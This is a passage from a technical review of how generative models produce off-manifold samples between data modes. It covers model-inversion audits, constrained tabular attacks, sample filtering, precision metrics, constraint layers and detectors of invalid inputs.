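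Gemini also makes mistakes, so the researchers had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Against these human labels, the classifier's false-positive rate was 43.70% and Gemini's was 15.13%, although another table in the paper lists Gemini's rate as 22.88%. The usual evaluation therefore does exaggerate success, but probably by less than the comparison with Gemini alone suggests.

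To explain the errors, the researchers compared failed reconstructions with ordinary photographs of other people, each paired at random with a person from the private data. In one test, the second classifier accepted 89.04% of the failed reconstructions as the target person but only 0.94% of the ordinary photographs. They conclude that many of the reconstructions contain adversarial features that fool one classifier and transfer to another. This is plausible, but a failed reconstruction may also share the target's hair or face shape, whereas a random stranger usually does not. Photographs of lookalikes would have been a better comparison.

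False alarms about privacy can also lead auditors who rely on the usual measure to choose a less effective defence. One defence retrains only the later layers of a network on the private photographs. It cut the attack's success rate from 84.69% to 34.17% by the usual measure, but only from 28.68% to 25.09% by Gemini's evaluation. Against two defences that remove shortcut connections from the network, the attack's success rate was higher by the usual measure, at about 43%, but lower by Gemini's evaluation, at 18% to 19%.

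Audits can also underestimate the leak. In the last two rows of the table, the attack and the target model are the same, yet Gemini's success rate falls by 25 points when the generator is trained on different faces. A failed reconstruction may mean that the model reveals little, that the generator cannot produce the right face, or that the search was too weak. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that adapting the attack raised its measured success in 25 of 26 tests on one network architecture. The paper also notes that researchers still conventionally use a separate classifier, Inception-v3, to judge high-resolution reconstructions.

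Ho and colleagues showed that reconstructions failed to match a person's identity, but this does not show that they were off the manifold, because a realistic photograph of the wrong person would also fail to match. Searching a generator removes the parts of the gradient that point away from the generator's range. This keeps the image among those the generator can produce, but some of those may be unrealistic.

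### Records that break the rules of their table

Records in tables are easier to check, because the columns often must obey known rules. In a credit-scoring system, for example, a customer's average transaction cannot be larger than their largest one. *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) warns that generators for such data often ignore these rules and may produce up to 100% unrealistic records. Earlier attacks on malware and intrusion detectors avoided the problem by changing only features that don't depend on others, but this excludes many possible attacks.

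The paper turns four generators, three GANs and a VAE, into attacks that take a real record and return an altered one. An attack succeeds only if the record changes little, the classifier gives a different answer, and the altered record obeys every rule. The paper gives the limit on the change as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another. It then adds a layer that repairs any record that breaks a rule. It tests the attacks against three neural networks, on four datasets with known rules.

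Repair made the largest difference for an attack called AdvWGAN on the Heloc dataset. Without repair, the attack succeeded on 31% of records, little more than the 28% that the classifier got wrong without any attack. Repair raised the success rate to 93%. The repair layer leaves valid records unchanged, so the whole gain came from records that had broken a rule. Auditors who ignored the rules would have counted impossible records as successes. If they had discarded those records instead, they would have concluded that the classifier was fairly safe, although slight corrections turned many of the records into valid attacks.

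The gain did not appear on every dataset. On the URL dataset, the same attack's success against the same network stayed at 73% after repair. On WiDS, no generator did better than the classifier's ordinary error rate. A genetic search that does not use a generator was the best attack in 9 of 12 comparisons. On WiDS, it reached 45% against a network on which AdvWGAN and its repaired versions reached at most 17%, so an auditor who used only generators would have missed this weakness.

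Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether records obeyed rules but did not measure whether they were on the manifold. A record with an average transaction of 990 and a maximum of 1,000 obeys the rule above, but a customer with thousands of varied purchases would be unlikely to have it. More rules would exclude more of these records, but not all of them. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that researchers still do not clearly understand what makes gradient-free attacks effective under realistic constraints.

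### When an unnatural input still matters

Not all of these cases are false alarms, because an attacker does not have to use natural inputs. If a website accepts any image file, a failure on a meaningless image is a real weakness even if no camera would take that picture. Riccio and Tonella similarly argue that tools that alter pixels are more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because these tools imitate an attacker but rarely produce images that a system would encounter in ordinary use.

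An off-manifold sample reveals a usable attack only if an attacker can deliver it as input. Someone near a runway could paint marks on it but could not choose each pixel that an aircraft's camera records. A fraudster could report an average transaction larger than the maximum if a form asks for both numbers, but not if the bank calculates both from the same list of payments.

The input must also cause harm. A shape halfway between a 2 and an 8 has no correct label, so a classifier that calls it an 8 has not mislabelled it. The result may still be a failure if the system should have rejected the shape, for example on a cheque. Testers would then need to check whether the system rejects such inputs, which comparing labels does not measure.

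The same image can be a false alarm in one audit and a real finding in another. A reconstructed face that fools two classifiers but looks nothing like the person reveals little about that person's appearance. However, an attacker could use it to impersonate the person on a login system that accepts uploaded images and relies on such a classifier.

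## Can the generator be changed so that it leaves the gaps empty?

In principle, a generator can leave the gaps empty if someone filters out its worst samples or builds it from separate parts. On standard image datasets, these methods have raised precision by at most a few percentage points, usually with some loss of recall. Most also don't stop an optimiser from searching the gaps.

### Discarding samples where the generator is steepest

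The smallest change is to keep the generator and filter its output. Tanielian and colleagues discard samples from the parts of latent space where the generator is steepest, measured by the Jacobian norm:

‖J(z)‖² = sum over all i and j of (∂G_i/∂z_j)².

Each term is the squared rate at which one output number, such as the brightness of a pixel, changes with one latent number. The norm is large between modes because a generator's output must change quickly across the gap to put few samples there. The clipped generator described earlier, which outputs Lz between two points and is constant beyond them, has a norm of L in the gap and zero elsewhere. Discarding every sample with a norm above zero would remove all its off-manifold samples and no others.

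Computing the norm exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each output number, or 784 for an MNIST image. Tanielian and colleagues instead estimate it by adding a little noise to the latent vector about ten times, averaging the squared change in the output, and dividing by the variance of the noise. They then discard a fixed share of the samples, those with the highest norms. For a GAN trained on nine Gaussian clusters in the plane, keeping the 70% of samples with the lowest norms gave almost perfect precision.

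However, a generator can also be steep where the data are real but rare. Suppose 99% of the data lie evenly between 0 and 1, and 1% lie evenly between 2 and 3. Suppose also that the generator increases with z, matches these frequencies and crosses the gap over a very narrow range of z. Its slope is at most 0.40 on the common interval but 1.45 in the middle of the rare one, because it spreads only 1% of the latent distribution over the same length. Discarding the steepest 1% of samples would remove about 88% of the genuine samples from the rare interval.

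### Estimating precision from nearest neighbours

Nobody knows the support of real images, so Tanielian and colleagues use an estimator by Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and others. It draws a ball around each real image, reaching to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around generated images. For images, the distances are between classifier features, not pixels.

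A single outlier can inflate this estimate. Let the real data be the points 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, let k be 1, and let the generated samples be 1.5, 2.5, 6, 8 and 12. The balls around the first five real points have radius 1 and cover everything from −1 to 5. The nearest neighbour of 10 is 4, so its ball has radius 6 and covers everything from 4 to 16. All five generated samples lie inside at least one ball, so precision is 100%. Without the outlier, only 1.5 and 2.5 would lie inside a ball, and precision would be 40%.

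As a remedy, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed the "density" score described earlier. A sample that lies only in an outlier's ball adds 1/k to the score's total instead of 1. In their illustration, the score falls from 100% to 60%. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) notes that outliers still influence density. Naeem and colleagues also point out that estimated precision can be below 100% even when the real and generated distributions are identical, so a precision of 91% does not mean 9% of samples are off the manifold.

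Tanielian and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true precision as the number of samples grows. As printed, however, their theorem assumes that both densities stay above a positive constant everywhere in the space considered, so it covers only cases where the two supports are identical and the true precision is 100%.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested precision, density and several newer metrics on simple cases with known answers, and every metric failed many of them. One case compares real data in two clusters with generated data in a single wide cluster that covers both. Small differences in the tables below are therefore weak evidence.

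### What the filter achieves on images

The table shows Tanielian and colleagues' results on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The methods in the last two rows change the generator itself.

| Method | Digits: precision | Digits: recall | Clothing: precision | Clothing: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 91.2% | 93.7% | 86.3% | 88.2% |
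| Keep the least steep 90% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| Keep the least steep 80% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 89.8% | 84.9% |
| Mixture of latent Gaussians | 89.0% | 93.6% | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Several generators | 93.4% | 92.3% | 87.4% | 88.1% |

The filter is much less selective on digits than on the toy data. Keeping 80% of the samples reduced the share that counted as unrealistic from 8.8% to 6.7%. The filter therefore removed about 39% of the unrealistic samples, but about five in six of the images it discarded had counted as realistic. It also raised the Fréchet inception distance from 24 to 33 on digits and from 260 to 396 on clothing, so the remaining samples matched the real images less well overall. Tanielian and colleagues argue, however, that this distance is unsuitable for disconnected data.

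They also applied the filter to BigGAN, a large GAN that generates ImageNet photographs of a requested class. Fixing the class reduces the problem, but a class such as "bubble" may still have separate parts. On difficult classes such as bubbles and house finches, the filter gave a better trade-off between precision and recall than BigGAN's usual method, which draws latent vectors from a truncated Gaussian. The usual method worked particularly well on simpler classes such as parachutes.

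### Filters based on the discriminator or on fixed regions

A GAN's second network, the discriminator, can also serve as a filter. If it is perfectly trained to classify samples as real or generated, its output is D = p/(p + p_G), where p is the true density and p_G is the generator's, so D/(1 − D) equals p/p_G. Samaneh Azadi and others use this ratio to decide how often to keep a sample. If D is 0.5 for ordinary samples and 0.01 in the gap, the filter keeps samples in the gap about 1% as often as ordinary ones. This method requires a discriminator trained with a classification loss, which many GANs lack. The discriminator is also trained on few examples from a gap that the generator rarely samples, so its output there may be inaccurate.

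Issenhuth and colleagues filter latent vectors instead of outputs, and do so during training as well as afterwards. They choose m unit vectors u_1 to u_m at equal distances from each other, and accept a latent vector z only if

the largest of z·u_1, …, z·u_m is above τ.

Both m and τ have to be chosen in advance. The rule is meant to remove the borders between regions, so that the generator learns from a latent distribution in m separate parts. As printed, it does not do this for three or more regions. If three unit vectors u_1, u_2 and u_3 are at 120 degrees to each other, the vector of length 3τ that points directly away from u_3 has a dot product of 1.5τ with both u_1 and u_2, so the rule accepts it even though it lies exactly on the border between their regions. The rule would separate the regions if every latent vector had the same length and τ were large enough.

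It raised precision in experiments. Each cell of the table gives precision, recall and coverage, which is the share of real images with at least one generated image inside their ball. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 72.8 / 62.6 / 79.3 | 64.2 / 63.1 / 66.0 | 75.7 / 60.1 / 83.0 |
| Discarding steep samples | 73.3 / 61.2 / 81.1 | 64.8 / 62.9 / 66.2 | 78.1 / 57.6 / 83.8 |
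| Mixture of latent Gaussians | 74.6 / 58.6 / 80.0 | 63.5 / 62.2 / 64.4 | 76.0 / 60.2 / 81.5 |
| Filtering latent regions | 74.9 / 59.2 / 82.6 | 65.6 / 61.5 / 66.4 | 77.8 / 60.1 / 83.5 |

Both filters lowered recall on CIFAR-10 but raised coverage. Part of the drop may come from how recall is measured. Recall is the fraction of real images that fall inside balls around generated images, and Naeem and colleagues show that scattered, unrealistic samples have large balls that can contain real images far from any good sample. Removing those samples lowers recall even if the generator reproduces the real data as well as before.

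### Separate latent clusters and separate generators

The mixture of latent Gaussians in both tables is a GAN called DeLiGAN. It raised precision on CIFAR-10 but lowered it on digits and CIFAR-100. This may be because nothing in its training makes different Gaussians produce different parts of the data, as Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018) point out in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*.

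One approach replaces the single generator with several small ones and picks one at random for each sample. Another network learns to guess which generator produced each image, and the training loss is lower when the generators' images are easy to tell apart. This makes two generators less likely to cover the same part of the data.

If there are fewer generators than pieces, at least one generator has to cover several pieces and fill the gaps between them. If there are more generators than pieces, several have to share a piece while training pushes them apart, so parts of that piece are lost. Even with the right number, the pieces are sampled at the wrong frequencies if they are not equally common and the generators are used equally often.

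Khayatkhoei and colleagues therefore start with more generators than they expect to need and learn how often to use each. The guessing network estimates each generator's share of the real data, and the probability of choosing that generator gradually moves to match. In a test with ten generators and data on four separate line segments, the model recovered the segments and phased out the surplus generators when the probabilities were learned, but failed when they were equal. On MNIST with 20 generators, learning the probabilities gave more accurate class frequencies than a single generator did, while keeping them equal gave less accurate ones.

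Another experiment used 20,000 photographs of faces and 20,000 of bedrooms. A single GAN produced blends of faces and bedrooms. Five generators with equal probabilities avoided the blends but produced other images that were neither a face nor a bedroom. With learned probabilities, the five generators produced neither kind of faulty image, and the Fréchet inception distance fell from 8.30 for the single GAN to 7.67. This is an easy case because faces and bedrooms are obviously separate, whereas for most data nobody knows how many pieces there are.

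Holes in the data are a different problem from gaps. The generator G(z) = (cos 3z, sin 3z) wraps a one-dimensional Gaussian around a circle, with a density that varies by only about 2%. An ordinary GAN can therefore fit a ring without filling the hole. A normalising flow cannot leave the hole entirely empty because its range is the whole plane. Several generators that each cover an arc can also form a ring, but a penalty on overlap may leave breaks where the arcs should meet.

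### Learning the manifold first, then the density

The two-step models of Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues are a larger change, designed to prevent manifold overfitting. First, an autoencoder learns an encoder g and a decoder G. Then a separate model learns the density of the codes that the encoder produces. If G(g(x)) = x for all real data, and the second model matches the distribution of the codes exactly, decoding its samples gives exactly the distribution of the data. The density along the manifold is then

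p(x) = p_Z(g(x)) / √det(JᵀJ),

where p_Z is the density of the codes and J is the matrix of derivatives of G at g(x).

Adding a flow over the codes of a VAE greatly improved image quality, cutting the Fréchet inception distance from 197 to 70 on MNIST and from 312 to 53 on house numbers. A VAE with about twice as many parameters reached only 184 on MNIST, so size does not explain the improvement. Training an ordinary model on noisy data and correcting for the noise when sampling is simpler, but it helped only sporadically in *Denoising Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022).

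But a two-step model can still fill the gaps. Suppose the encoder maps the upper of the two arcs to codes from 0 to 1 and the lower arc to codes from 2 to 3. The decoder can return every real point perfectly, so the theorem applies. A flow with a single latent Gaussian still has to give some density to codes between 1 and 2, and a continuous decoder turns those codes into a path across the gap. Latent diffusion models also have this two-step structure, and the one described earlier produced illegal chessboards 11.7% of the time.

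The theorem no longer guarantees the right distribution if the first step learns the wrong manifold, even if the second step is perfect. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction error is above zero in practice, and that for some shapes no smooth encoder can remove it. A circle has one dimension, for example, but any continuous encoder that gives each point a single number must give two different points the same code. The manifold's number of dimensions is also unknown. A model with too few dimensions cannot represent the manifold, and if it has too many, the codes may themselves form a thin set. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used 20 dimensions for all their image experiments without tuning that number. When they tried to add a second step to a GAN for high-resolution images, the reconstruction errors were too large for the second step to help.

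The density of the codes is also an unreliable safeguard. The researchers tested whether a density threshold could separate the kind of data a model was trained on from another kind. For a model trained on clothing and tested against digits, accuracy rose from 36% with an ordinary flow to 95% with one of the two-step models. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, it rose from 19% to at most 49%, still below the 50% that guessing would give.

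### Flow matching and other recent designs

Newer generators face the same obstacle. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) describes how flow-matching models that start from a single Gaussian leave thin bridges of probability between separate modes. In physics, a bridge may consist of forbidden states, such as a particle inside a barrier. The paper proposes a mixture model in which a gating network sets the weight of each component, so the number of active components can change with the input, for example from one to two.

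*Learned harmonic mean estimation of the marginal likelihood for multimodal posteriors* (2026) gives a more optimistic view. It reports that ordinary flows tend to place noticeable probability on such bridges, and recommends flow matching as better suited to distributions with several modes. The two views are compatible because flow matching can make a bridge very thin but cannot remove it.

*Twist Flow for Inverse Problems* (2026) studies generators that reconstruct a cause from a measurement when several separate causes are possible. It applies the connectedness argument to the high-density region of latent space and concludes that a model covering several separate high-density regions of the data must have a fault, such as a spurious bridge or probability outside the true high-density set. However, a generator can cross a gap between such regions and still reproduce the data exactly, as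 the earlier example of the function T shows.

Starting the flow from a distribution that is already in separate pieces might avoid the problem, but this is not always possible with flows that move every point along a straight line. These flows are attractive because they can generate a sample in one step. *One-Shot Generative Flows* (2026) shows that, within the class of flows it studies, no straight-line flow exists when the starting and target distributions are the same distribution with disconnected support.

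### When higher precision harms rare inputs

For a defence such as invert-and-classify, losing a rare kind of real data can be worse than filling a gap. Suppose class A usually appears at 0 and occasionally at 4, while class B appears at 6. A generator that fills the gaps can reproduce an input at 4, and the classifier correctly labels it A. If a filter removes both the gap and the rare variant, the nearest point the generator can produce is 6, so the defence misclassifies a genuine input as B without any attack. Rejecting inputs that are too far from their projection would avoid the wrong label but turn away a legitimate user.

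Average recall can hide this. If the variant makes up 0.2% of the data, losing it lowers recall by at most 0.2 percentage points, less than the 0.4-point margin of error that Tanielian and colleagues report for their filtered digits. Coverage can miss the loss too, because the balls around isolated real points are large. In the example with the outlier at 10, a generated sample at 4.5 counts as covering the outlier. Testers would need to measure recall separately for each rare group that matters, which requires knowing about the group in advance.

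### What a latent search can still reach

A filter applied during sampling does not restrict an optimiser that searches the latent space directly, such as the projector in invert-and-classify, unless the search also applies the filter. The other remedies also leave ways to reach the gap.

| Remedy | What must be chosen in advance | How a search can still reach the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding steep samples | The share to discard | It ignores the filter |
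| Filtering latent regions | The number of regions and the threshold | It moves through rejected latent vectors |
| Mixture of latent Gaussians | The number of Gaussians | It moves from one Gaussian to another |
| Several generators | At least as many generators as pieces | It uses a generator that covers two pieces |
| Two-step model | The dimension of the manifold | It uses codes that no real data point has |

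Several generators protect best if each covers only one piece. A projector can then search each generator separately and keep the closest output, and no search has to cross a gap. Each search must also stay within the latent region used in training, because training does not constrain what a generator produces outside it. Khayatkhoei and colleagues, for example, draw every latent number from between −1 and 1.

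## Can the optimiser be kept on the manifold, or warned when it leaves?

If people can write down the rules that valid data satisfy, software can enforce them on every output, including those an optimiser chooses. But a point can satisfy every rule and still lie off the manifold. Where the rules are incomplete, one can limit the search, train a detector, or check each result independently.

### Constraint layers for tables

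In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) add a final layer to a tabular generator to correct any record that breaks a rule. The rules must be linear inequalities, such as "a patient's highest haemoglobin level is at least as high as the lowest". The layer processes the columns in a fixed order. For each column, it calculates the smallest and largest values the rules allow, given the columns already processed, and moves any value outside that range to the nearest allowed one.

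A value that looks acceptable in one column may leave no valid value for a later one, so the layer derives implied rules in advance. It does this by combining pairs of inequalities to eliminate the later column. For example, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ > 5 together imply x₁ > 5. With a safety margin of 0.1, the layer turns (7, 3) into (7, 5.1) and (3, 3) into (5.1, 5.1).

Stoian and colleagues prove that if the rules don't contradict each other, every record the layer corrects obeys all of them, and records that already obeyed them stay the same. They tested five generators on six datasets. Without the layer, more than half of the generated records broke at least one rule in 16 of the 30 combinations, and with it no record broke any.

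In the two-arc example, any set of linear rules that accepts all the real data also accepts off-manifold points in the gap. The point (0, 0.75) is off the manifold, but it lies halfway between the real points (0, 1) and (0, 0.5). If two points satisfy a linear inequality, so does every point on the line segment between them.

*Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extends the method to rules joined by "or", which can describe separate regions. For items that lie between −3 and −2 or between 2 and 3, the rule "x ≤ −2 or x ≥ 2" would exclude the gap. A correction that can land on either side has to jump between them somewhere, so the combined generator is no longer continuous and need not fill the gap. However, someone has to know where the gap is to write the rule.

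Corrected records remain easy to tell from real ones. Stoian and colleagues trained classifiers to separate the two and measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a classifier rates a random synthetic record as more likely to be synthetic than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average was between 0.898 and 0.937 for generators trained with the layer, compared with 0.892 to 0.954 without it. This doesn't prove that the corrected records are off the manifold, because a classifier can also exploit differences in how often realistic records appear.

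Nobody attacked the layer in these experiments. Its guarantee would hold against an attacker as long as every record passes through the layer, but the guarantee covers only the written rules. An attacker can aim for records that obey those rules, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did when they turned tabular generators into attacks.

### Steering a sampler into a safe set

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, enforce a rule while a diffusion or flow model is generating a sample. The user supplies a smooth function h that is zero or higher for every permitted output. Sampling starts from noise, which almost never satisfies the rule, so the method adds an allowance ε that is large enough to admit the noise and shrinks to zero by the last step. At each step, the sampler draws its random noise first and then adds the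 smallest push that ensures

h(next) + ε(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · (h(now) + ε(now)),

where Δt is the step size and α controls how quickly a sample may approach the limit. If this holds at every step and αΔt is at most 1, the sum of h and ε never falls below zero. The allowance is zero at the end, so the final sample satisfies h ≥ 0. The proof is sound, and it allows safe sets that consist of several pieces.

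The software enforces this condition only approximately, replacing h with a straight line. Suppose the safe set is a disc of radius 1, with h = 1 − x² − y², and almost no allowance is left. If a sample at (1, 0) moves sideways to (1, 0.1), h stays at 0 under the approximation but actually falls to −0.01. Such errors shrink with the step size, but Gadginmath and colleagues have no bound on how they add up over a whole run. All of their samples satisfied the rules in experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

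One of their experiments has a safe set in two pieces: a generated bedroom must contain one of two given windows. If h_A and h_B are the functions for the two windows, the larger of them should be at least zero. They replace this maximum with the smooth formula

(1/β) · ln(exp(βh_A) + exp(βh_B)),

which is always slightly too high. With β = 50 and both functions at −0.01, it gives about 0.004, so a point outside both pieces passes. Subtracting (ln 2)/β would fix this. The error probably made no difference in the experiment, because sampling settled on one window within the first few steps.

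According to a second theorem, the KL divergence between the steered samples and those of the original model has a finite upper bound. This is false as stated. If the safe set is x ≥ 0 on a line, the smallest push needed for safety can move a sizeable share of the samples to exactly the same point. The original model gives any single point a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite. The proof fixes the noise in a step and then wrongly treats the result of that step as still random.

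In a robotics test, the method made an arm's planned movements smoother. The original model broke the smoothness rule 14 times per episode on average, and the steered one never did. The task score stayed at 0.92, while the time to generate a plan rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds. But the rule measures only smoothness, so a plan in which the arm never moves would get the highest possible value of h.

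An image experiment shows the same limitation. The rule required the bottom third of a bedroom picture to be dark. An older method, which corrects the image directly at every step, met the rule with what looked like a strip of black tape, while the barrier method met it with plausible furniture. Both pictures obeyed the rule, so checking the rule alone would not show which one was realistic.

The guarantee also depends on having a reliable formula for h. When Gadginmath and colleagues used image classifiers instead, the classifiers sometimes rated unsafe images as safe, so the method did not intervene. In a latent diffusion model, exact compliance did not carry over from the latent space to the decoded image. Gadginmath and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, such as a search for starting noise that makes the approximation errors add up.

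### Penalties for leaving the data

A softer limit charges the optimiser for moving away from the data:

maximise S(x) − λ · d(x) over the generator's outputs x.

Here S is the score, d is the distance to the nearest real example, and λ sets how heavily distance is penalised. The earlier example of a misleading scorer used the parabola S(x) = 3.76 − 0.20x² for items between −3 and −2 or between 2 and 3. It gives 3.76 to the point 0, in the middle of the gap, and 2.96 to the real item at 2. The point 0 is 2 away from the nearest real item, so with λ = 0.5 its penalised score is 2.76, which is below the real item's 2.96.

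This reverses the choice between those two points, but it doesn't keep a search out of the gap. With λ = 0.5, the best point overall is x = 1.25 (or −1.25), with a penalised score of 3.07. The optimum moves to the real item only when λ reaches 0.8, the slope of the parabola at x = 2. In general, the penalty has to rise faster than the score as the search leaves the data. A squared-distance penalty never quite does so here, because it is almost flat close to the data.

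Adversarial examples show that neural-network scorers can be very steep, so a penalty large enough to keep the optimiser on the manifold may also rule out useful new designs. Some methods penalise improbable latent vectors instead of distance from the manifold. This can pull the search towards the gap between clusters, because the best border between two equally common clusters runs through the centre of the latent Gaussian, where the density is highest.

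An uncertainty-aware scorer can replace distance with its own doubt:

maximise μ(x) − κ · σ(x),

where μ is the predicted score and σ is its uncertainty. In the earlier drug-design example, expected improvement favoured a distant candidate (predicted score 1 below the best so far, uncertainty 1) over a nearby one (equal to the best so far, uncertainty 0.1). With κ = 1, their penalised scores relative to the best so far are −2 and −0.1, so the nearby one wins.

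This works only if the estimated uncertainty grows off the manifold. A common way to estimate it is to train several scorers and measure how much they disagree. But parabolas fitted to different large random samples of the items above would all peak in the gap at nearly the same height, so the estimated uncertainty would be low where the error is largest.

There is little evidence of how well these penalties work against an adversary. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato tested their constraint in a search for good molecules, with no opponent trying to defeat it. The training of conservative objective models, described earlier, comes closer to an adaptive attack, but it covers only one kind of search.

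### Searching among a pretrained model's outputs

Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models*, restrict the search to latent vectors that look like ordinary random draws. Their method, O³, starts with a few "seed" vectors, each of which already produces a known output, and searches over weighted combinations of them:

z = w₁z₁ + … + w_K z_K, with w₁² + … + w_K² = 1.

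The condition on the weights keeps the vector's length realistic. In 784 dimensions, a typical Gaussian vector has a length of 28. The plain average of two such vectors has a length of about 20, far outside the range of ordinary draws. With weights of 1/√2 instead of 1/2, the length is again about 28. O³ uses only non-negative weights and maps them onto a (K − 1)-dimensional cube that standard optimisers can search.

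This prevents some drastic failures. In one test, an image model received only the prompt "A vehicle", while the score measured how well each image matched a more specific hidden description. Bayesian optimisation with O³ clearly beat picking the best of the same number of random images, but a version that did not correct the length of the latent vectors did not. An evolutionary search in the model's full latent space produced only black images.

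However, the model's output can be off the data manifold. The cube is connected and a deterministic sampler is continuous, so if two seeds produce points on separate pieces of the data, some combinations of those seeds must produce points in the gap. The statistical argument for O³ also doesn't cover the point the optimiser selects. The combined vector has the same distribution as a random draw when the weights are fixed in advance, but an optimiser picks the weights after seeing the scores.

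The most demanding test was designing proteins of 600 amino acids. Each design was scored on the mismatch between its structure and the one that AlphaFold2, a separate neural network, predicted for it. After 200 evaluations, the median run of random sampling had a best mismatch of 2.33 and no successful designs. With random seeds, O³ reached 1.19 and found seven successes. With the best 24 of 100 random designs as seeds, it reached 1.08 and found twelve. The 200 evaluations don't include those of the 100 random designs.

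"Successful" here refers only to the mismatch. The original criterion also limits AlphaFold2's estimate of its error, and O³ did not meet that limit. The search optimised agreement with AlphaFold2, so it could have found designs that exploit the network's mistakes. Willis and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack to test for this.

### A flow that bends when its input is wrong

Another approach is to leave the search unrestricted and detect when it has gone wrong. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) builds a detector into a flow-matching model that makes predictions from an input, or "condition", such as today's weather. An ordinary flow's output varies smoothly with its condition, so an impossible condition usually still produces a plausible-looking forecast. The paper's method, Diverging Flows, trains the model to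 behave abnormally on impossible conditions so that these can be detected.

For each valid condition, training creates an invalid one nearby, usually by searching for the small change that most increases the flow's error. Two extra loss terms then train the flow's velocity under the invalid condition to differ from the correct velocity in size and direction. At prediction time, the detector compares the path from noise to output with a straight line between the same endpoints, travelled at constant speed. For example, if a one-dimensional path runs from 0 to 1 and is at 0.9 instead of 0.5 halfway through, its deviation at that moment is 0.4. The detection score is the sum of these deviations over all steps.

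The simplest test used a spiral in the plane. Valid conditions lay on the spiral and invalid ones elsewhere in the surrounding square. In the generation task, the model should produce a random point on the spiral for any valid condition. In the prediction task, it had to predict the next ten points from one. The last column shows how many invalid conditions passed at a threshold set to accept 95% of valid ones.

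| Task | Detector | AUROC | Invalid conditions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Ordinary flow, likelihood | 0.493 | 97.0% |
| | Ordinary flow, path deviation | 0.495 | 98.0% |
| | Diverging Flows | 0.981 | 4.6% |
| Prediction | Ordinary flow, likelihood | 0.566 | 98.9% |
| | Ordinary flow, path deviation | 0.594 | 94.5% |
| | Disagreement among three flows | 0.688 | 88.8% |
| | Diverging Flows | 0.998 | 1.0% |

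The special training matters, because the same path measure was almost useless on an ordinary flow. Prediction error hardly changed. The weak result for three separately trained flows also supports the concern about using disagreement to measure uncertainty.

On temperature maps with artificial hot spots in cold regions, Diverging Flows had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.863 for the three flows. It was less reliable when trained on handwritten digits and tested on Japanese characters, with an AUROC of 0.860. Using random points instead of nearby ones as invalid training examples lowered its AUROC on the spiral prediction task to 0.662.

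Tsakonas and colleagues prove that a path must bend if its velocity differs enough from the constant velocity between its endpoints. But their training does not ensure this difference, because its loss terms compare the velocity with the correct velocity instead. Suppose the noise is centred on the origin and the real outputs lie around (10, 0). A flow that moves the noise at constant speed to around (−20, 0) has the wrong speed and direction, so it satisfies both loss terms. Its path is still straight, so its detection score is zero. The evidence that invalid conditions produce bent paths is therefore experimental.

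The detector also judges the condition and not the output. An ordinary, valid weather map could still lead to an off-manifold forecast.

### Why calibration does not cover chosen inputs

Tsakonas and colleagues set their threshold by split conformal calibration, which turns the scores of known valid conditions into a limit on false alarms. With M valid conditions and a permitted false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score at position

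⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in ascending order, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 conditions and α = 5%, it is the 95th lowest score. A new valid condition then exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time, provided that it comes from the same source as the calibration conditions.

The calibration limits false alarms, but not how many invalid conditions pass. On the generation task, the ordinary flow and Diverging Flows have the same limit on false alarms, but the ordinary flow accepts 98.0% of invalid conditions and Diverging Flows accepts 4.6%. A density threshold also doesn't limit how many invalid conditions pass.

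The measured 4.6% also does not apply to an attacker, because it is an average over invalid conditions that weren't chosen to fool the detector. Even an attacker who submits 100 random invalid conditions has a 99% chance of getting at least one past it. An attacker who knows the detector can search directly for an invalid condition with a nearly straight path. Tsakonas and colleagues used an adversarial search to create training examples, but did not report an adaptive attack on the finished detector.

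An earlier detector shows how misleading ordinary test results can be. It used local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. Xingjun Ma and colleagues found that adversarial examples tended to have higher values than ordinary images inside a classifier, and trained the detector on this difference.

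Athalye and colleagues found in 2018 that this detector missed adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. The detector had learned to recognise some attacks rather than a property shared by all off-manifold inputs.

### Independent validation and its cost

The remaining option is to check each candidate with a method that wasn't used to find it. For physical systems, this can be a simulator or the governing equations. Gadginmath and colleagues trained a diffusion model on trajectories of the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly-shaped curve. The unsteered model produced the right shape but the wrong trajectory for the given starting point. Software can detect this error with little computation by checking each step against the equations. For turbulent flow, an accurate check may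 require the compute-intensive simulation that the generator was meant to replace.

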